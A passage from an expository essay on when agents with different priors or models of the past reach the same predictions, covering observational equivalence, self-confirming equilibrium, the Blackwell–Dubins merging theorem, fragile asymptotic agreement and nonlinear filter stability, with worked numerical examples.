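Ben's answer now matches Ana's, and no number of agents sharing the machine could tell the two models apart, even though everything in his model was fixed before the agent arrived and everything in hers depends on a toss that hadn't happened yet.

Armstrong proves that the same thing can be done with any POMDP, for any finite number of turns. In his construction, the world begins in a hidden state that includes a list. The list specifies a starting state, the next state for every state, action and turn, and the agent's observation for every state and turn. The probability of a list is the probability of its starting state multiplied by the probabilities of all the chance results in it. The world follows its list, so nothing is random after the start, and an agent that knows the rules can only learn about the initial state.

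For an environment with five states and two actions, Armstrong's general recipe produces a deterministic model with 488,281,250 states for a single turn, though one with eight states would work as well. The number grows with the number of turns, so the recipe needs infinitely many states if the game has no end. An agent can use any counterfactually equivalent deterministic version to track what it is learning about the initial state. Armstrong shows that any weighted average over the initial states of one version, such as the probability that the right button would have given amber, can be calculated from any other equivalent version.

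Every disagreement about chance can therefore be restated as a disagreement about the past. If Ana thinks a button has a 50 per cent chance of giving green and Ben thinks it has a 70 per cent chance, they can both say that last night's setting decided the colour and that they differ about how probable a green setting was. Their forecasts are as far apart as before, so restating the dispute does not produce decoupling. Decoupling occurs when they agree on the odds but disagree about whether the tosses have already happened. They then make the same predictions, even about buttons that nobody presses.

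This undermines the distinction between disputes about history and disputes about the world's randomness, because an agent in a POMDP cannot always tell them apart from its observations. But the equivalence covers only the observations that the model contains. An engineer who opened the machine and found last night's results on a slip of paper would settle the matter. The theorem proves that a model with such a list of results exists, which is not a reason to believe that the machine contains one.

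### When equal forecasts lead to different choices

The expected value of an action is a sum over histories and future observations. Let U(h, a, x) be how much an agent values taking action a and then observing x, if the true history is h:

Value of a = Σ P(h | data) × P(x | h, data, a) × U(h, a, x), summed over all h and x

If U doesn't depend on h, the histories average out, leaving the predictive distribution:

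Value of a = Σ P(x | data, a) × U(a, x), summed over all x

If U does not depend on h, two agents with the same values and the same forecasts for every available action rank the actions identically, whatever each believes about the past. If U does depend on h, their beliefs about the past can also affect the ranking.

A promise is the simplest case. Suppose Ana and Ben each promised £100 to charity if the coin under the cup landed heads, and each wants to keep the promise even if nobody ever looks. Ana pays and Ben keeps his money, although they make the same predictions about the cards from the dealer who ignored the coin.

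Regret depends on what would have happened otherwise, so agents who count it can choose differently even when their models are only observationally equivalent. Suppose the machine pays £10 for green and nothing for amber, and the player can take £4 instead of playing. Ana, with her coin, and Ben, with his single setting, both expect to win £5 on average by pressing a button. Suppose each also counts it as a loss, pound for pound, when the other button would have paid more. Ana expects that to happen one time in four, which lowers the average value of playing from £5 to £2.50, so she takes the £4. In Ben's model the other button would always have given the same colour, so he expects no regret and plays. If he switched to the model with two coins, his expected regret would rise to £2.50 and he would take the £4 as well.

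Blame often depends on the same question. Suppose an operator presses the left button, the lamp shows amber, and somebody gets hurt as a result. A judge who punishes people only for harm they could have avoided has to ask what would have happened if the operator had pressed the right button. Ana's model gives an even chance that this would have prevented the injury, and Ben's single-setting model gives no chance. The denier's verdict on Oswald depended more directly on the past.

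### Moves that nobody makes

Agents with equal forecasts make equal choices only if the forecasts cover every action they might take, and most evidence concerns the actions they do take. Barnett and Crutchfield give an example using channels, devices that turn an input sequence into an output sequence. One channel counts the 1s it has received since the last 0 and flips the next digit whenever the count is odd. Given the output of the Even Process, it produces the Golden Mean Process with the 0s and 1s exchanged. Infinitely many other channels produce the same output from this input. One of them could differ only when a 0 arrives after an odd number of consecutive 1s, which never happens in the Even Process. Someone who used no other input could not tell which channel they had.

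In games, the untested input is a move that nobody makes. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) describes a situation in which every player does what is best given their beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens when they play. Their beliefs about what would happen after other moves may be wrong, but nobody makes those moves, so nobody sees anything that contradicts the beliefs. A Nash equilibrium is stricter, because each player's strategy must be a best response to the others' actual strategies.

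*Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) uses a game in which a peasant can either eat her seed corn or plant it. If she plants it, a dictator decides how much of the harvest to take.

| What happens | Peasant gets | Dictator gets |
|---|---|---|
| The peasant eats the seed | 1 | 0 |
| The peasant plants, the dictator takes everything | 0 | 4 |
| The peasant plants, the dictator takes one unit | 3 | 1 |

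Suppose that the dictator would take only one unit, but the peasant gives the heavy tax a probability of 0.9. She expects planting to bring her 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 units, which is less than the 1 she gets by eating the seed, so she eats it, as she would at any probability above two thirds. Every season goes as she predicted. The dictator also predicts correctly that nobody will plant, and the dictator's plan for taxing a harvest never affects either player's payoff because there is never a harvest to tax. This is a self-confirming equilibrium, although the peasant loses 2 units a season because she is wrong about the tax.

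This self-confirming equilibrium is not a Nash equilibrium, since a peasant who knew the dictator's plan would plant. But if the dictator really would take everything, eating the seed would be part of a Nash equilibrium, and the village would look the same, so outsiders could not tell whether the peasants were mistaken, however long they watched. In some larger games, a self-confirming equilibrium leads to outcomes that no Nash equilibrium produces. Fudenberg and Levine proposed conditions in 1993 that were meant to rule this out. *Strongly Consistent Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Kamada, 2010) gives a counterexample to their theorem and proves an alternative version with a different consistency condition.

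The peasant's pessimism could come from a belief about the past. Suppose she believes that the dictator took the whole crop the last time anyone planted, and her neighbour believes that the dictator took a quarter of it. As long as both eat their seed, they make the same correct predictions, but their beliefs about the past still affect what they expect from planting. The neighbour expects to keep 3 units and so has good reason to plant, and one harvest would give the peasant evidence about the dictator. Observational equivalence excludes this case because it requires the two models to agree for every possible rule of action, including rules that neither the peasant nor her neighbour follows.

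### Why some mistakes last longer than others

People tend to discover that a belief is false when it leads them to try something new. In another version of the game, the dictator commits to taking everything if there is a war, which has a probability of one half, and one unit otherwise. Planting brings the peasant 1.5 units on average, so she plants, and the dictator averages 2.5. An adviser sees in the records that the heavy tax raises four units and the light tax one, and recommends the heavy tax every year. The peasants then eat their seed instead of planting it, and revenue falls to zero. The Lucas critique, named after the economist Robert Lucas, describes this error. Fudenberg and Levine observe that the failure provides the evidence needed to correct the error, though the correction may be slow and costly.

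A false belief that puts people off a good policy produces no such evidence. In the second example, an international agency advises two countries on whether to grant monopolies to foreign investors. Each unit of investment yields 3 units of welfare under a monopoly and 4 under competition. Both countries normally grant monopolies. One time in ten, one of them refuses, and the investor puts everything into the other. The agency's statisticians find that refusing brings a country nothing, while granting a monopoly brings 3.3 on average. If both refused, the investor would still invest in both, and each would get 4. The agency has plenty of accurate data but has never seen both countries refuse at once, so it keeps recommending monopolies.

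Experiments can break the pattern if the players care enough about the future. Suppose the peasant believes the dictator's tax policy is permanent and values all seasons equally. Planting once lowers her expected payoff by 0.7 units, from 1 to 0.3, but gives her a one in ten chance of discovering that the tax is light. That discovery would earn her 2 more units in every later season, so four later seasons are enough to justify planting. If she gave the light tax one chance in a hundred, she would need 49. If she gave it no chance, she would never plant, and so would never see the kind of evidence that the denier sees and explains away.

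Fudenberg and Levine report that patient players experiment enough to correct false beliefs about the direct results of their own unusual moves, but that false beliefs about play two or more steps away from normal can survive. For example, the code of Hammurabi allowed some accused people to clear themselves by surviving in the river, which relied on the belief that the guilty were more likely to drown. Testing that belief would require one person to commit a crime and another to send the offender to the river. By contrast, the first thief to survive would have disproved a belief that lightning strikes every criminal dead.

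## Theorems on when different priors end in the same predictions

The peasant kept her false belief about the tax because she never planted, so nobody saw the evidence against it. Suppose instead that two agents differ only in their priors and watch the same endless stream of observations, which neither can influence. In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that the agents' predictions converge under one condition, which was missing from Armstrong's argument about the denier.

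### The Blackwell–Dubins theorem

Let Q be the distribution that generates the observations and P an agent's predictive distribution, both over infinite sequences. The theorem requires Q to be absolutely continuous with respect to P, which means that any event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q. An event can be a fact about the whole sequence, such as the long-run proportion of heads, or about its first few items. If the condition holds, then with Q-probability 1 the total variation distance between P's and Q's forecasts of the whole remaining future goes to zero as observations accumulate.

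Q can also stand for a second agent's beliefs, and then the two agents may disagree about whether they will converge. In an exercise from *Merging of Opinions*, QuantEcon's online lecture on the theorem, one person thinks a coin's chance of heads is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1/2, and another thinks it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the coin favours tails, their forecasts converge. If it favours heads, the distance between their forecasts goes to 1, because no run of tosses can persuade the first person that the chance of heads is above 1/2. The first person is therefore certain that their forecasts will converge, while the second thinks the probability is 1/2.

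### How the proof works

The proof tracks the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the two distributions made the record so far:

Z_n = Q(first n observations) / P(first n observations)

A ratio of 5 means that the record was five times as probable under Q as under P. Each new observation x multiplies the ratio by Q(x | data) / P(x | data). If P is used to average over what might come next, the expected value of the new ratio is

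Σ P(x | data) × Z_n × Q(x | data) / P(x | data) = Z_n × Σ Q(x | data) = Z_n

So under P, the ratio is a martingale, meaning that its expected value after the next observation equals its current value. A gambler's fortune in a fair game has the same property.

A martingale that cannot fall below zero converges with probability 1. If the ratio kept swinging from below 1 to above 2 and back, a gambler could buy each time it was low and sell each time it was high, and so make an average profit from a fair game on a limited stake. Joseph Doob proved that this is impossible. The ratio therefore approaches a limit, Z, with P-probability 1. By absolute continuity, it also converges with Q-probability 1, because the sequences on which it fails to converge have probability zero under P and therefore under Q. Absolute continuity also makes Z the factor that converts P's probabilities for whole sequences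 into Q's. The set of sequences with Z = 0 therefore has probability zero under Q, so the limit is positive with Q-probability 1.

The next step connects the ratio to the forecasts. For any particular continuation of the record, Q's probability is P's probability multiplied by Z / Z_n, the factor by which the ratio will still change. If that factor is 1 for every continuation, the two forecasts are identical. In general, the distance between them is half the average amount by which the factor differs from 1:

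d_n = (P's average of |Z − Z_n|, given the data) / (2 × Z_n)

The denominator approaches a positive number, so it remains to show that the numerator, the average change still to come, approaches zero. The ratio settling does not guarantee this, since a small chance of an enormous jump could keep the average high. The proof therefore splits Z at a cap M. The expected change in the capped part approaches zero because that part is bounded and settles. The part above the cap contributes at most twice the amount by which Z exceeds M, which is zero for a high enough cap because Z is finite.

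### Two opinions of one coin

QuantEcon works through the case of two people who watch the same coin. The sceptic starts with a prior called Beta(1,8), which has the same effect on forecasts as having already counted one head and eight tails. The optimist starts with Beta(8,1), the reverse. After n tosses with k heads, their probabilities for heads on the next toss are:

Sceptic: (1 + k) / (9 + n)

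Optimist: (8 + k) / (9 + n)

After n tosses the gap is 7/(n + 9), however the coin lands. It starts at 0.78 and is about 0.011 after 600 tosses. The distance between their forecasts of the whole future shrinks much more slowly. In QuantEcon's simulation with a coin that lands heads 65 per cent of the time, that distance fell from 0.99 to 0.23 over 600 tosses.

The two measures differ because an endless run of tosses would reveal the coin's exact bias, so a forecast of the whole future includes a forecast of the bias. After 600 tosses, each person's distribution for the bias has a standard deviation of about 0.019, and the centres of the two distributions are 0.011 apart. That difference hardly affects the forecast of a single toss, but it is more than half a standard deviation, so the two people still give noticeably different probabilities to an event such as "the long-run frequency is above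 0.65". The difference between the centres shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but the standard deviations shrink only in proportion to 1/√n, so for this coin the distance between the two forecasts of the whole future is about 5.85/√n. It falls to 0.01 after about 340,000 tosses, compared with 691 for the gap on the next toss.

The theorem does not cover a coin with a fixed bias of 0.65, because both people spread their probability over a continuous range of biases and so give zero probability to a long-run frequency of exactly 0.65. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem explains why their predictions still converge with each other. Their forecasts for the next toss also approach 0.65, but their predictions about the whole future never converge to the true probabilities.

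QuantEcon also ran 80 simulations that do fit the theorem, drawing each coin's bias from the sceptic's prior. The average distance was 0.49 after 500 tosses and 0.30 after 2,000. The slowest runs had coins that almost never landed heads, which the optimist had thought extremely unlikely.

### Why a zero prior on the past can be harmless

P and Q in the theorem are distributions over observations. A past fact that nobody observes affects them only through the observations it makes more or less probable. An agent can therefore give zero probability to the true history and still satisfy the condition, as long as it gives some positive probability e to another history that predicts the same observations. For every event A about the observations,

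P(A) ≥ e × Q(A)

because that history alone contributes e × Q(A) to the agent's average. If P(A) is zero, Q(A) must be zero as well, which is absolute continuity. De Heide (2021), in *Bayesian learning*, describes such an agent as holding a "grain of the truth", a term that comes from the game theorists Kalai and Lehrer. For the denier, the final miracle is the grain.

The condition is also very nearly necessary. Suppose the agent considers every finite record possible but assigns zero probability to some event about the endless sequence that has a positive probability in reality. The agent will keep assigning it zero probability. If the event is occurring, its true probability given the growing record approaches 1, and so does the distance between the forecasts. The denier's forecasts of the whole future thus converge with everyone else's if its substitute histories together allow everything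 that can really be observed. Armstrong's condition that the world be complex and random enough matters only because such a world is more likely to provide a substitute history.

### The most that a false belief can cost

The same inequality limits how much worse the agent's forecasts can be in total. Statisticians often score a forecast by its log loss: if the agent gave probability p to what then happened, the loss is ln(1/p), measured in units called nats. Certainty about what happens costs nothing, and a probability of one half costs 0.69 nats. Because the probabilities of successive observations multiply, their losses add up, and the total loss on a record is ln(1/P(record)). The inequality gives P(record) ≥ e × Q(record), and taking logarithms turns this into

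ln(1/P(record)) ≤ ln(1/Q(record)) + ln(1/e)

The first term on the right is the loss of someone who forecasts with the true distribution. The agent's excess loss is therefore at most ln(1/e), however long the record. A prior of one in a trillion for the substitute history gives a limit of 27.6 nats. In the numerical version of the Kennedy example, the denier lost about 2.3 nats on the first news bulletins and 25.3 on the next 2,500 items. This nearly reached the limit, so the denier could do little worse than other people from then on. The limit also means that the denier can assign a probability of one half or less at most 39 times to something the standard account treats as certain.

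But the losses can come at any time. A denier could put almost all its probability on a flawless plot whose members have sworn to confess in November 2063, on the hundredth anniversary of the shooting. Until then it would predict each new item as well as anybody. On the anniversary it would be almost sure of a confession, and when none came, it might lose most of the 27.6 nats in one day. Its long record of good forecasts would not have revealed the problem, but asking it in advance about 2063 would have.

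Mailath and Samuelson (2019), in *Learning under Diverse World Views*, consider people who see the same data and correctly understand how an event depends on the facts, but have different priors. They prove that almost any finite sequence of beliefs about the event, however long, is consistent with some prior. The main restriction is that good news must be possible whenever bad news is. Theorems may guarantee that beliefs eventually converge, but people with different priors can still disagree by almost any amount at any given date.

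New evidence can increase the distance before it shrinks. In an example from QuantEcon, one agent assigns probability 0.2 to each of five possibilities, while the other assigns them 0, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4, so the distance is 0.2. If both then learn that the answer is one of the first two, the distance rises to 0.5, because the first agent is now evenly divided between them and the other is certain.

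### Forecasts that never meet

If there is no miracle, and every plot the denier considers has a 1 per cent chance of exposure with each new item, the denier gives a probability of 0.99 that the next item will expose nothing. If there is in reality no plot, this forecast never changes, and the denier's excess loss grows by about 0.01 nats per item, passes 27.6 nats after 2,750 items and keeps growing. The proof fails here because the likelihood ratio rises by about 1 per cent with each item and never settles.

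The forecasts differ by only 0.01 on the next item, but over the whole future the distance between them is 1. The denier's probability that the plot survives n more items is 0.99^n, which approaches zero as n grows, so the denier is certain that the plot will eventually be exposed. In reality, the probability of exposure is 0. The two distributions are therefore singular, meaning that some event has probability 1 under one and 0 under the other. The denier gives every finite run without exposure a positive probability and rules out only an endless one, so no finite record can settle the matter for it.

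Shizuo Kakutani found a test for when this happens. It applies to sequences of independent observations, provided that both distributions allow the same outcomes at each step. For an observation with two outcomes, to which one agent gives probabilities p and 1 − p and the other q and 1 − q, the overlap between them is

ρ = √(p × q) + √((1 − p) × (1 − q))

The overlap ρ is 1 if the agents agree exactly and smaller if they don't. Kakutani's criterion adds up the shortfalls, 1 − ρ, over all the observations to come. If the sum is finite, each distribution is absolutely continuous with respect to the other and the forecasts converge. Otherwise, the distributions are singular and the distance over the whole future stays at 1.

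Suppose one genuine item in a thousand contradicts the assassination by honest error, while the denier expects one in a hundred. The overlap is about 0.9977, so each item adds 0.0023 to the sum. The sum therefore grows without bound, as it would for any fixed disagreement, however small. It is finite only if the disagreement shrinks fast enough.

In the original case, where exposure never happens, a calculation shows how fast the denier's chance of exposure must fall for its forecasts to converge. Suppose the denier thinks the plotters improve with practice, so that the chance of exposure at item m is 1/(m + 1)². Multiplying the chances of survival gives a probability of one half that nobody ever exposes the plot. Because the denier gives the truth a positive probability, its forecasts converge. If the chance of exposure falls only as 1/(m + 1), the plot survives n items with probability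 1/(n + 1), which approaches zero. The denier still considers eventual exposure certain, and the distance stays at 1.

### Agreement about the near future

An exposure chance of 1/(m + 1) is fairly natural, because it follows for an agent that believes in a plot but has no idea how leaky it is, and so considers every leak rate between 0 and 1 equally likely. After n items without a leak, this agent expects a leak at the next item with probability 1/(n + 2), and a leak somewhere in the next k items with probability k/(n + k + 1). After 2,500 items, these probabilities are 0.0004 for the next item and about 0.04 for the next hundred. The agent considers a leak about as likely as not by the time the record has doubled in length. As the leak-free record grows, the agent's forecast for any fixed number of future items becomes arbitrarily accurate, but its forecast of the whole future never improves.

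According to QuantEcon, Kalai and Lehrer named the two kinds of convergence in 1994. Strong merging, the kind Blackwell and Dubins proved, is convergence over the whole future, and weak merging is convergence over every fixed finite horizon. De Heide notes that weak merging follows if the forecasts for the next observation alone converge. Lehrer and Smorodinsky studied other weaker forms of merging in *Compatible Measures and Merging* (1996).

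Weak merging may be the more useful idea for most practical purposes. The agent with the unknown leak rate has a total loss of ln(n + 1) nats after n items, or 7.8 nats after 2,500. The denier with the miracle lost 25.3 nats on the same items. The leak-rate agent's loss has no upper limit, but it would reach the denier's only after about a hundred billion items. So on a record of a few thousand items, the agent that never converges over the whole future forecasts better in total than the one that does.

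Kalai and Lehrer (1993) studied repeated games in which each player starts with a prior over the other players' strategies, updates it as the game goes on, and chooses the best reply to what they expect. If the players' beliefs rule out nothing that their actual strategies can produce, they learn to predict the play, and their behaviour approaches a Nash equilibrium. The result concerns actual play, so players can remain wrong about moves that nobody makes.

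Absolute continuity is a more awkward assumption in a game than with a coin, because each player's strategy depends on beliefs about the others. A player's beliefs therefore have to allow for strategies that are themselves replies to guesses about that player. Later work by Sandroni, which QuantEcon also lists, showed that conditions somewhat weaker than absolute continuity are enough for this type of convergence.

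### Agreement about the evidence but not about the fact

Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, ask whether two people whose forecasts have converged will also agree about the fact behind the evidence. They usually will if they both know exactly how the evidence depends on the fact, but if they are even slightly unsure, they may disagree about the fact forever.

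The paper gives the example of a country suspected of having a secret nuclear weapons programme. Radioactive residue at one site is strong evidence, and residue at three sites looks conclusive. But if inspectors find it everywhere they look, the natural conclusion is that their instruments are faulty or are responding to something in the local geology. Too many positive results can stop supporting a hypothesis because people use the same results to judge both the hypothesis and the instrument.

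The paper's formal example can be put in these terms, with figures added for illustration. Ana starts with a probability of 1/3 that the programme existed, and Ben with 2/3. Ana thinks that about 70 per cent of soil samples will test positive if it existed and about 30 per cent if it didn't. Ben thinks the figures are about 75 and 25. Each is confident of these to within a percentage point, but allows one chance in a thousand that the test is uninformative, in which case any frequency of positives is equally likely whether or not the programme existed. After a very long run of samples, their beliefs depend on the frequency they have seen:

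| Positive samples in the long run | Ana: programme existed | Ben: programme existed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.33 | nearly 1 | 0.67 |
| 70% | nearly 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 30% | nearly 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 25% | 0.33 | nearly 0 | 0.33 |

If 70 per cent of the samples are positive, Ana becomes nearly certain that the programme existed, because that is the share she expected if it did. Ben expected 75 or 25 per cent, so he decides that the test is uninformative and returns to his prior on whether the programme existed. Both now predict that 70 per cent of future samples will be positive, and no further samples will change either mind. Their priors leave every frequency possible, so they meet the condition of the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, and their forecasts converge as it requires.

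Before the testing starts, Ana and Ben are each almost certain that they will learn the truth. Each is also almost certain that the other will not, because each expects frequencies that the other would dismiss. Making them surer of their figures does not remove the problem. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, for every model in which the meaning of the evidence is known, some arbitrarily small uncertainty about that meaning will produce substantial lasting disagreement.

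The theorem shows only that some small uncertainties have this effect. Under a further technical assumption, whether agreement survives depends on how quickly probability falls as frequencies get further from the expected one. Agreement is fragile if the decline is slow and polynomial, as in a Pareto distribution, but survives if it is fast and exponential, as in a normal distribution. Even in fragile cases, the two people's beliefs can come together while there is only enough evidence to distinguish large differences in frequency, and stay close for a long time. They may separate again once there is enough evidence for small differences to matter.

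Ana and Ben could avoid the disagreement by refusing to doubt the test, but their forecasts would be worse. If 60 per cent of the samples turned out positive, that would be nearer to what each expects with a programme than without one, so both would become certain that the programme had existed. Ana would go on predicting 70 per cent and Ben 75 per cent, whatever the inspectors found. They would agree about the past but disagree about the future, which is the opposite of decoupling.

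With the coin under the cup, disagreement lasted because the cards were unrelated to the coin. Here the samples are relevant, but no sample separately shows what a positive result means. The disagreement doesn't matter for predicting the next sample, but a government deciding whether to impose sanctions needs to know about the programme. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that most economic decisions are like the government's, because what people gain or lose depends on the underlying fact rather than on the frequency of signals about it.

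### How much the condition asks

The usual objection to the Blackwell–Dubins theorem is that it assumes too much, because it guarantees success only to an agent whose prior already allows for the truth. De Heide points out that no agent can allow for every possible truth, even in theory. The log-loss limit gives a short proof. For any agent, there is a possible world that produces, each day, whichever of two outcomes the agent considers less probable. The agent gives each day's outcome a probability of at most one half, so it loses at least 0.69 nats every day, and its total loss grows without limit. Someone who knew this world's rule would lose nothing. If the agent had given that rule any positive prior probability, its excess loss would have been bounded, so it must have given the rule zero.

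The objection is correct, so the theorem does not show that evidence always leads people to agree. The objection weakens the argument about the denier less, because that argument needs a substitute for only one particular history. Whether the denier has that substitute depends on its prior, and the theorem does not apply to an agent that lacks it.

Judging forecasters by bets avoids the assumption that anybody's prior includes the truth. *Convergence of opinions* (Vovk, 2023) considers two forecasters who repeatedly issue forecasts for the entire future, and proves that either their forecasts converge in total variation or at least one forecaster is discredited. A gambler discredits a forecaster by betting at the forecaster's own odds and multiplying a limited stake without bound. A gambler who kept betting against exposure at the odds of the denier without a miracle would multiply the stake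 by about 23,000 over 1,000 items, and the winnings would have no limit. Against the denier with the miracle, the same gambler could never multiply the stake by more than a trillion.

Another reply is to let the agent add hypotheses later. In the "open-minded" Bayesian schemes of Wenmackers and Romeijn, which de Heide analyses, the agent begins with a short list of hypotheses. In one version, it also reserves some prior probability for hypotheses that nobody has proposed yet. When somebody proposes a new one, the agent gives it part of this reserve, then updates on how well the hypothesis would have predicted the evidence so far.

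An agent of this kind converges to the truth if the true hypothesis is on its list and new hypotheses eventually stop arriving. If they keep arriving, it may not converge, because people can tailor them to the existing data. Suppose that a fair coin has been tossed 30 times and somebody proposes that the coin was bound to produce exactly that sequence. This hypothesis gives the record probability 1, while the fair-coin hypothesis gives it less than one in a billion. Even with a prior of one in a million, the new hypothesis ends up about a thousand times as probable as the fair coin, so the agent adopts its prediction for the next toss. Later tosses soon refute it, but another tailored hypothesis can take its place. De Heide shows that a stream of such hypotheses can distort the forecasts forever, even though the true hypothesis has been on the list all along.

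De Heide's remedy is to give a new hypothesis no credit for old evidence. The agent treats the hypothesis as if it had predicted the past exactly as well as the agent did, so it starts with the probability taken from the reserve, and only later observations can raise that probability. Because the reserve is limited, new hypotheses can never completely crowd out the true one. De Heide proves that once somebody has proposed the true hypothesis, the agent's forecasts for the next observation converge to the true probabilities. De Heide leaves open whether forecasts over longer horizons also converge.

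The remedy slows learning when the old evidence should count in favor of the new hypothesis. Suppose that the denier has seen 2,500 items with only the thorough conspiracy to explain them, and somebody then suggests the miracle, to which the denier gives a probability of one in a billion. If the old evidence counts, the miracle immediately becomes about 80 times as probable as the conspiracy. Under de Heide's rule, the denier would have to see another 2,062 items before it considered the miracle the better explanation.

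## Theorems on when a process forgets its past, and when it does not

Unlike De Heide's denier, who had to wait until somebody suggested the miracle, an agent that expects the world to change at random always allows for histories in which something changed unseen. It can therefore give the true past a probability of zero and still reach the right view of the present. Filtering theory, the branch of probability about tracking things that can't be observed directly, has exact results on when this happens.

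### A hidden state and the rule for tracking it

A hidden Markov model is a POMDP without the actions: a hidden state changes at random from step to step and produces an observation at each one. The filter is the rule by which an agent updates its probabilities for the present state, and it has two parts. The agent first allows for the state having moved:

P(new state) = Σ P(old state) × P(new state | old state), summed over all old states

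It then applies Bayes' rule to the new observation. The first part can raise a probability from zero, which Bayes' rule never can.

Suppose a machine in a locked room runs on a high or a low setting, and switches from one to the other with probability 0.1 each minute. Ana is certain that it started on high, and Ben is certain that it started on low. Neither can observe anything. If an agent gives "high" a probability of p now, then a minute later the agent's probability is

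0.9 × p + 0.1 × (1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8 × p

As with the weather in the imaginary town, the gap between the two agents' probabilities shrinks by a constant factor. Each minute multiplies it by 0.8, so it is 0.107 after ten minutes and 0.012 after twenty, and both probabilities approach one half. Ben's probability that the machine started on high stays at zero.

### Adding a sensor

Suppose both of them now have a sensor that reads the setting correctly 90 per cent of the time, and the machine actually started on high. If the machine never switches and Ben knows this, the readings never improve his forecasts. He keeps forecasting a "high" reading with probability 0.1, although 90 per cent of the readings are "high".

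Let him allow one chance in a trillion, each minute, that the machine switches. Each "high" reading multiplies Ben's odds on "high" by nine (0.9 divided by 0.1), and each "low" reading divides them by nine. He reaches even odds when the "high" readings outnumber the "low" ones by k, where

9^k = 10^12, so k = ln(10^12) / ln 9 = 27.6 / 2.2 = 12.6

On a high machine the sensor gives nine "high" readings for each "low" one, so the surplus grows by 0.8 per reading on average. Ben therefore needs about 16 readings (12.6 / 0.8) to conclude that the machine has switched. From then on he forecasts "high" with a probability close to 0.9, as Ana does.

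The switch is the merging event, since a machine that started low and switched is in the same state as one that was high all along. No switch took place, but Ben only had to consider one possible, as the denier did with the miracle. His prior for a switch in any given minute equals the denier's prior for the miracle. The denier needed 2,062 Kennedy items to make the miracle its leading explanation because each item favoured the miracle over the thorough conspiracy by only about 1 per cent, whereas each of Ben's readings favours the switch by nine to one.

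The table compares these cases with two others. In one, the machine never switches but Ben starts with a tiny probability for "high" instead of zero. In the other, he allows for rare switches but has no sensor.

| Chance of a switch each minute | Sensor | Ben's prior for a high start | Ben's view of the present | Ben's view of the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | None | 0 | Within 0.012 of Ana's after 20 minutes | Never changes |
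| 0 | 90% accurate | 0 | Wrong for ever | Never changes |
| 0 | 90% accurate | 10^-12 | Right after about 16 readings | Right at the same time |
| 10^-12 | 90% accurate | 0 | Right after about 16 readings | Never changes |
| 10^-12 | None | 0 | Gap to Ana's halves in about 660,000 years | Never changes |

Mixing, the random movement of the state, makes the starting point irrelevant, but by itself it leaves Ana and Ben equally ignorant of the setting. Correction by observation brings an agent to the truth, but only if the agent gives the truth some probability. *Discrete time nonlinear filters with informative observations are stable* (van Handel, 2008) describes the same two mechanisms. Either the hidden process forgets its start, or the observations are informative enough to make the start irrelevant whatever the process does. When correction works alone, as in the third row, the disagreement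 about the past also disappears. Decoupling from a zero prior needs at least a little mixing, which in the fourth row gives the truth some probability, so that observations can correct the agent.

### Why readings cannot undo the mixing

If the machine switches often and the sensor is on, both mechanisms operate every minute. A surprising reading can then temporarily widen the gap between the agents' beliefs. For example, if Ana assigns "high" a probability of 0.99 and Ben assigns it 0.95, a "low" reading changes these probabilities to 0.92 and 0.68.

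The disagreement shrinks steadily if we measure it by dividing Ana's odds on "high" by Ben's. A reading leaves this ratio unchanged, because Bayes' rule multiplies both odds by the same number, but movement of the state reduces it. With the 0.1 machine, after the first minute and before any reading, Ana's odds are 9 and Ben's are 1/9, so the ratio is 81. Each further minute multiplies the logarithm of the ratio by at most 0.8. After twenty minutes the ratio is below 1.07, and the two probabilities differ by at most 0.016, whatever the readings were.

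The sensor usually speeds up forgetting. After three "high" readings in the first three minutes, the gap is 0.010, compared with 0.512 without a sensor.

Baxendale, Chigansky and Liptser (2004), in *Asymptotic stability of the Wonham filter*, use a general form of this ratio, the Hilbert projective metric, to study processes with any finite number of states, observed in continuous time through random noise. They prove that if the process can get from every state to every other, the probabilities for the present state computed from any two priors converge exponentially. Filtering theorists call such a filter stable. The theorem covers a prior with all its weight on one wrong state, so it allows Ben's zero.

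When each state can change directly into every other, they also give an explicit upper limit on the average difference. For a two-state machine that switches once in ten minutes on average, this limit falls by 18 per cent a minute. The limit starts higher if the agent gave the true starting state a lower probability, and each tenfold drop in that probability adds about eleven and a half minutes to the wait for any given accuracy. If the agent gave the true starting state zero probability, this limit is infinite, but the general theorem still guarantees convergence.

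### A forgetful process with a filter that remembers

Even if a process forgets its start, an agent who watches it may not. In 1996, Ocone and Pardoux published a theorem that the agent will also forget, as long as the agent does not exclude the true start. But their proof relied on a 1971 result by Hiroshi Kunita, and Baxendale and colleagues point out a serious gap in Kunita's argument, which they illustrate with an example that goes back to Kaijser and to Delyon and Zeitouni.

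A pointer moves round a dial with four positions, always in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 and back to 1. It stays at each position for a random time that averages one minute. A lamp is lit exactly when the pointer is at 1 or 3. At the start the lamp is lit. Ana gives position 1 a probability of 0.9 and position 3 a probability of 0.1, while Ben gives them 0.4 and 0.6, so both consider either position possible.

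Without the lamp, Ana and Ben would soon almost agree. After ten minutes, their probabilities for the pointer's position would differ by about 0.00003, because the random waiting times make it uncertain how far the pointer has moved. With the lamp, they can count every move, so their disagreement persists. After four moves the pointer is back where it began, so Ana again gives position 1 a probability of 0.9 and Ben gives it 0.4. After four million moves they still differ by 0.5.

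Kunita's argument assumed, roughly, that if the distant future of a process carries no information about its start, then knowing that future adds nothing to what the observations reveal about the start. The dial is a counterexample. The pointer's position a year from now is no evidence about where it began, and the lamp's record doesn't show whether it began at 1 or 3. Together they determine the starting position exactly, because anyone who has both can count the moves backwards from the final position. Baxendale and colleagues quote the mathematician David Williams, who wrote that this kind of step had "tripped up even Kolmogorov and Wiener".

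Any noise in the lamp restores forgetting. If two moves happen in quick succession, an observer with a noisy lamp may miss both and end up two positions off, which is the difference between Ana and Ben. Suppose there is a one in a hundred chance of an unnoticed pair of moves before each recorded move. Each recorded move then multiplies the gap by 0.98, so after a hundred recorded moves it has fallen from 0.5 to 0.07. Van Handel's 2008 paper reports that, in general, if a process forgets, a mild condition on the noise is enough to ensure that its filter does too.

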